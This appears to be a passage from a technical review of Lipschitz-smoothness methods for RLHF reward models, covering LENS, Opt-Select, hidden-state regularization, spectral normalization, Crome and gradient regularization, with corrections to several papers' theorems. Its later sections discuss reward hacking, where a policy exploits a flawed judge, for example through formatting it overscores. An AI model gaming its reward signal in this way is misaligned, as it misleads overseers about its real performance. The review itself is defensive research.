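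Local smoothness is probably not the main reason the synthetic data helps. If it were, adding noise directly to the features should have helped more than it did. The autoencoder may do better than raw noise partly because it avoids producing vectors unlike those of any real response, but it also uses the label, since it has separate final encoding layers for preferred and rejected responses. When Tao and colleagues made the two groups share all layers, the score on HH-RLHF with fourfold augmentation fell from 1.96 to 1.47, barely above the 1.43 without synthetic data. The separate layers may capture what preferred responses have in common across prompts, which is a much broader regularity than similarity between neighbours.

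The score also depended on the amount of noise. It was 1.63 at a variance of 0.001, 1.96 at 0.01, and 1.51 at 1.0. Theorem 1's guarantee is strongest with no noise, but synthetic pairs that barely differ from the originals add little to training.

### Does the theory show that synthetic pairs help?

Theorem 2 claims that, given enough original pairs, augmentation reduces the reward model's estimation error, which is its expected loss minus that of the best possible network. Let $N$ be the number of original pairs and $kN$ the number after augmentation. The proof bounds the error without augmentation by

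$$C\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}$$

and the error with augmentation by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{D}{kN}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,B N^{-p}.$$

$C$ and $B$ are constants, $D$ is the number of features plus a small term for the confidence level, and $p$ is the rate at which the reconstruction error falls as $N$ grows. More pairs shrink the square-root term, but imperfect synthetic vectors add a bias.

With very heavy augmentation, the ratio of the augmented bound to the original one approaches

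$$\frac{B}{C\sqrt{D}}\,N^{1/2-p}.$$

Augmentation improves the bound only if this ratio is below 1. If $p$ is less than 1/2, the ratio grows with $N$, so the condition sets a maximum number of original pairs. The paper derives a minimum instead, because its last step reverses the inequality.

In the paper's appendix, Tao and colleagues estimate $p = 0.26$, $C = 0.24$ and $B = 5.63$. With 4,096 features, these values put the threshold at about 66 pairs. The correct inequality favours augmentation only below that threshold, whereas they conclude that it helps above it. With the 1,000 pairs used in the main experiments, unlimited augmentation makes the bound about 1.9 times worse. The benefit would persist in large datasets only if the reconstruction error fell faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$, an exponent about twice the measured one.

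Correcting the inequality doesn't repair the rest of the argument. The proof compares upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't imply a lower error. If one error is at most 10 and another is at most 5, the first could still be 1 and the second 4.

It also counts the $kN$ pairs as independent data. By that reasoning, copying every comparison eight times would divide the sampling error by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, although the copies contain no new information. Synthetic pairs differ from the originals but inherit their labels, so if an annotator picked the worse response, every version of that pair is likely to be mislabelled. The bias term also leaves out the latent noise, which doesn't shrink as $N$ grows unless the developer reduces it.

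The experiments support LENS as a method more strongly than the corrected theory does. Fourfold augmentation improved the score at every dataset size from 100 to 50,000 pairs, for example from 0.68 to 0.93 with 100 pairs. Theorem 2 doesn't explain this improvement.

### Penalising a response along with its neighbours

*AMPO* assumes a Lipschitz condition on the language model's probabilities. In its experiments, the language model writes 32 responses to each prompt and an existing reward model scores them. Training on all 32 takes a lot of compute, so the method promotes the highest-scoring response and penalises $k$ others. The Lipschitz condition is meant to help choose these $k$.

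Let $p_i$ be the probability of response $i$ and $A_{ij}$ the distance between the embeddings of responses $i$ and $j$. The paper assumes that if training reduces the probability of response $j$ to zero, then $p_i \le L A_{ij}$ for every other response except the promoted one. If training does this to a whole set $S$, the nearest member of $S$ imposes the tightest limit:

$$p_i \le L \min_{j \in S} A_{ij}.$$

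Low-reward responses should matter most, so each response gets a weight $w_i = \exp(\bar r - r_i)$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ the average. Multiplying each limit by its weight and adding them up gives

$$\sum_i w_i p_i \;\le\; L \sum_i w_i \min_{j \in S} A_{ij}.$$

The method, Opt-Select, picks the set $S$ that minimises the sum on the right. This means solving the weighted $k$-medoids problem, which asks for the $k$ given points that, used as centres, minimise the weighted sum of distances from each point to its nearest centre. $L$ multiplies the whole sum, so the developer doesn't need to know it to choose $S$. An approximate version swaps one response at a time until no swap lowers the sum, which is then at most five times the minimum.

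The derivation does not require the neighbours of a bad response to be bad. Good responses also have positive weights, so pushing them down counts as a benefit in the objective. Suppose four candidates have almost the same embedding, with rewards 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and a fifth, at distance 1 from them, has reward 0. Penalising only the fifth gives a weighted sum of about 3.3, while penalising only one of the responses with reward 0.9 gives about 2.1. Opt-Select minimises this sum, so it penalises a good response instead of the worst one.

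Suppressing neighbours is useful only if the reward is also smooth. If the reward has Lipschitz constant $K$, responses within distance $A$ of response $j$ have rewards of at most $r_j + KA$. With $r_j = 0.2$, an average reward of 0.5 and $K = 2$, neighbours are guaranteed to be below average only within a distance of 0.15. A wrong explanation of Schrödinger's cat can be much closer than that to a correct one. If the condition on probabilities held, penalising the wrong explanation would suppress the correct one too, unless the correct one was the promoted response.

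The paper also claims that Opt-Select maximises the expected reward. But the promoted response's probability has no upper limit, so the language model could always assign it probability 1. Every set $S$ therefore allows the same maximum expected reward, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one set over another.

For the experiments, the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each selection rule. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks on which a judge model compares the answers with those of a baseline, and the table shows how often the trained model won:

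| Which responses training penalises | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Only the worst one (SimPO) | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| The $k$ lowest scores | 50.8% | 35.3% |
| The lowest score in each of $k$ clusters | 52.4% | 39.4% |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 37.9% |

Before training, the model's win rates were 28.4% and 26.9%. Spreading the penalties across different kinds of response seems to help, but simple clustering did slightly better than the rule derived from the Lipschitz condition. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. But clustering chooses the lowest-scoring response in each neighbourhood, which makes it less likely to penalise a good response next to a bad one.

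### Keeping the language model's features

Training a reward model usually starts with a reward head whose weights are random. Early updates can then distort features that the language model learned from much more text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, protect the features by also keeping the original head, which predicts text. Both heads use the same hidden states, and the loss is

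$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

In the simplest version, the text loss falls when the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. The team compared several ways to train a reward model from a language model with 2 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy with 40,000 and then 400,000 training pairs, on held-out pairs from the same source and on two other datasets:

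| Training method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 63.9% → 63.8% | 68.6% → 66.4% | 68.2% → 69.5% |
| Standard | 68.8% → 72.1% | 70.3% → 73.4% | 69.1% → 71.2% |
| Three standard models combined | 69.9% → 72.8% | 72.2% → 76.8% | 71.1% → 73.7% |
| With the text loss | 71.5% → 73.2% | 78.7% → 79.8% | 73.0% → 73.4% |

With frozen features, ten times as much data made almost no difference on the same source, which suggests that the features were the bottleneck. The text loss helped most on HHH-Alignment and when data were scarce. It also raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from 76.3% to 79.5%.

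Yang and colleagues (2024) don't limit any slope. The reward head can still have large weights, and the hidden states can still change a lot after small edits to the text. The method preserves more of the pretrained features, including any weaknesses they have. If those features put a sentence next to its negation, the text loss doesn't directly train the model to separate them.

### Limiting the slope everywhere

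Two older techniques do limit the slope. Researchers developed them for generative adversarial networks in 2017 and 2018. Others later used them in reinforcement learning, for networks that predict future reward and for rewards learned from demonstrations.

Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. No layer can then increase distances, and common activation functions can't either, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For example, a network whose three layers have stretching factors of 2, 3 and 0.5 has a constant of at most 3 before normalisation and at most 1 afterwards. Multiplying the normalised network's output by $M$ changes the bound to $M$.

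The resulting network can be much flatter than the limit requires. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by ten, and the next layer divides the first by ten and doubles the second. Each layer has a stretching factor of 2, but together they multiply both coordinates by only 0.2. Normalisation halves each layer's output, so the combined factor falls to 0.05, a twentieth of the permitted slope. In a reward model, this could reduce the reward variance that reinforcement learning needs.

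Normalising only the reward head leaves the feature map unrestricted. Limiting how sharply the reward can change with the text requires controlling every layer of the language model. This is difficult for attention layers because they multiply their inputs together, so their slope can grow with the size of those inputs.

A gradient penalty works through the loss instead of the architecture. One version adds

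$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \lVert \nabla_z r_\theta(z)\rVert - M\big)^2$$

at sampled feature vectors $z$, where $\nabla_z r_\theta(z)$ is the gradient of the score. With $M = 2$ and $\lambda = 10$, a slope of 5 adds 90 to the loss and a slope of 1.5 adds nothing. But the penalty acts only at the sampled points. If a steep strip takes up a thousandth of the region, a batch of 100 random points misses it about 90% of the time. Over many batches some points will fall inside, but reinforcement learning may later move to places where the developer never sampled any.

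Both techniques treat all directions alike. The earlier reward model gave accuracy a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 2, although the true reward was twice the accuracy. Its Lipschitz constant is 2.06, so a limit of 2 hardly affects it. Scaling the model down to meet a limit of 0.5 reduces the weight on length to 0.49 and the weight on accuracy to 0.12, so length still counts four times as much as accuracy.

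### Sensitive in some directions, flat in others

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, set different requirements for different kinds of change. Their method, Crome, adds two types of training pair to ordinary comparisons:

- In a causal pair, a language model rewrites an answer to improve or damage one quality, such as factual accuracy. The better version gets the preferred label.
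- In a neutral pair, two existing answers appear under an unrelated question and get a tie label. Since neither answers the question, their differences in length or style shouldn't affect the score.

A language model first lists the qualities that matter for the question, so nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance. Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. Causal pairs use the Bradley-Terry loss. For a neutral pair with score difference $\Delta$, the loss is

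$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 at a difference of 2. (The paper prints this term with an extra minus sign, which would push the scores apart.)

A reward function should have a slope near zero between the two responses in a neutral pair, however far apart they are, but it should give clearly different scores to the responses in a causal pair, even when they are close together. A single Lipschitz constant can't express both requirements.

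Training on Google's Gemma-2-9B with the Bradley-Terry loss gave these accuracies on RewardBench. The middle column is RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons:

| Category | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

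Crome's advantage over RRM comes mostly from safety, and Crome does worse than RRM on hard chat. In best-of-32 selection with a version that reads both responses at once, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better than a standard reward model's 45% of the time and worse 22% of the time. The rest were ties.

Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench, the benchmark of edits that shouldn't matter, because the original was not yet public. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 edits. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% from the original pairs to the edited ones, compared with 21.5% for RRM. So most of its lead on edited text seems to come from higher accuracy on the original pairs, and only a small part from a smaller drop under the edits.

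The choice of neutral pairs affects which benchmark improves. Neutral pairs with unrelated questions worked best on the original RewardBench. On the edited pairs, the best variant rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, and labelled the two a tie. Tie labels can also be wrong. For example, people may well prefer a harmless irrelevant answer to a dangerous one, even though neither addresses the question.

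The paper's theory suggests why this approach might need fewer examples than covering feature space with balls. In an idealised model, every attribute is either present or absent, and the reward depends on only a few. The error then depends on the number of irrelevant attributes only through its logarithm. With five relevant attributes, going from 10 irrelevant ones to 10,000 multiplies the number of examples needed by about 3.4. But the result assumes that each edit changes exactly one relevant attribute, which a language model's rewrites only approximate.

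### Smoothness in the language model's parameters

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is. They change how the language model trains against it. If $\phi$ stands for the language model's parameters and $J(\phi)$ for its average score, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2.$$

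The penalty favours parameters at which a small change to the language model has little effect on its average score. This is smoothness in $\phi$, whereas the Lipschitz condition on rewards concerns how the reward changes with the response. To avoid a computationally demanding second derivative, the method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one experiment, this raised the time for a parameter update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

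A Lipschitz reward enters through the team's explanation of why flatness should help. Suppose the true reward has constant $L$, and the reward model gives scores more than $K$ apart to two responses at most $\delta$ apart, where $K > L\delta$. The true rewards can't differ that much, so the reward model must be wrong about the pair. If such pairs occur with probability $P$, the reward model's expected Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

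$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $K = 2$, the better response should win at most 62% of the time, but the reward model predicts at least 88%. If a tenth of pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.013. Ackermann and colleagues then argue that flat maxima in the parameters make such pairs rarer. This step assumes that responses are continuous and normally distributed around an average, which isn't true of text.

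The gradient penalty did better than the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty in two experiments. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a language model with 3 billion parameters beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with the Kullback-Leibler penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers and had also supplied the preference labels. In the other experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned school mathematics from the scores of a small language model acting as judge. Its real accuracy started at 37.5%, then fell to 1.9% without any penalty but rose to 55.5% with the Kullback-Leibler penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

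The mathematics result doesn't support the Lipschitz assumption, though. Changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward in such tasks may not even be continuous. The method may work there for another reason, such as avoiding odd formatting that the judge scores too highly. They also warn that the method offers no protection if the reward model gives undeserved high scores across a broad, flat region, and that it might even steer the language model into that region.

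### Choosing a value for L

Any method that uses an explicit Lipschitz constant needs a value for it. Setting the value too low can produce false guarantees, and setting it too high makes the guarantees too weak to be useful. In the earlier example with a margin of 1.5 and distances summing to 0.5, $L = 2$ guaranteed a margin of 0.5. Assuming $L = 3$ would guarantee nothing. Assuming $L = 1$ would guarantee a margin of 1.0, which can be wrong if the real constant is 2.

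A limit on the reward model's own slope has a similar problem, because it suppresses both noise and real differences. For example, two responses might be 0.1 apart with a true margin of 0.1. If ten annotators compare them, at least seven choose the better one about a fifth of the time, and seven wins out of ten give an estimated margin of 0.85. A slope limit of 2 reduces this to 0.2, which is much closer to the true margin. But if two responses are equally close and one contains a serious error, the true margin might be 3. The limit still allows a difference of only 0.2, so the model predicts that 55% of people prefer the correct response when 95% do.

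Developers can try several limits and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. This finds a good compromise for responses like those in the dataset, but it doesn't test the distant responses that reinforcement learning may produce, where a steep reward model can be most wrong. A slightly stricter limit might therefore be better for training, but developers can't use the held-out loss to work out how much stricter it should be.

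### Measuring L

Comparisons can give a lower bound on the true reward's Lipschitz constant, $L$. In the earlier example, 82 votes out of 100 gave a lower limit of 1.07 on the margin. If the two responses are 0.5 apart, $L$ is probably at least $1.07/0.5$, or about 2.1.

The closest pairs are the most informative about abrupt changes, but also the hardest to measure. For two responses of similar quality, $n$ labels give the margin a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by the distance $d$ gives the standard error of the slope:

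$$\frac{2}{d\sqrt{n}}.$$

Measuring a slope with a standard error of 1 takes 400 labels for a pair 0.1 apart and 40,000 for a pair 0.01 apart. With fewer labels, the largest slope in a dataset may come from label noise on a close pair, so the lower bound must allow for noise and for the number of pairs examined.

A finite sample can't give an upper bound on $L$ over a continuous region. Suppose we know the exact rewards of 1,000 responses and no slope between them exceeds 2. In a gap between them, the reward could rise by 3 within a distance of 0.01 and fall back. The sample would be the same, but $L$ would be at least 300. Real responses are finite in number, so an upper bound is possible in principle, but only by checking responses nobody has compared. Statistical methods can extrapolate from the largest observed slopes, but they have to assume how the unobserved ones are distributed.

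A trained reward model's Lipschitz constant is easier to bound because the model's weights are available. With a linear head, the length of the weight vector is the exact Lipschitz constant with respect to the last hidden state. For a network with several ordinary layers, the product of the layers' stretching factors is an upper bound, though often a loose one. People's preferences have no weights to inspect, but a search for small edits with large effects, such as changing 408 to 418, can raise the lower bound on $L$ faster than random pairs can. If a long search stops finding steeper pairs, a moderate $L$ becomes more plausible, but only for the kinds of edit that the search included.
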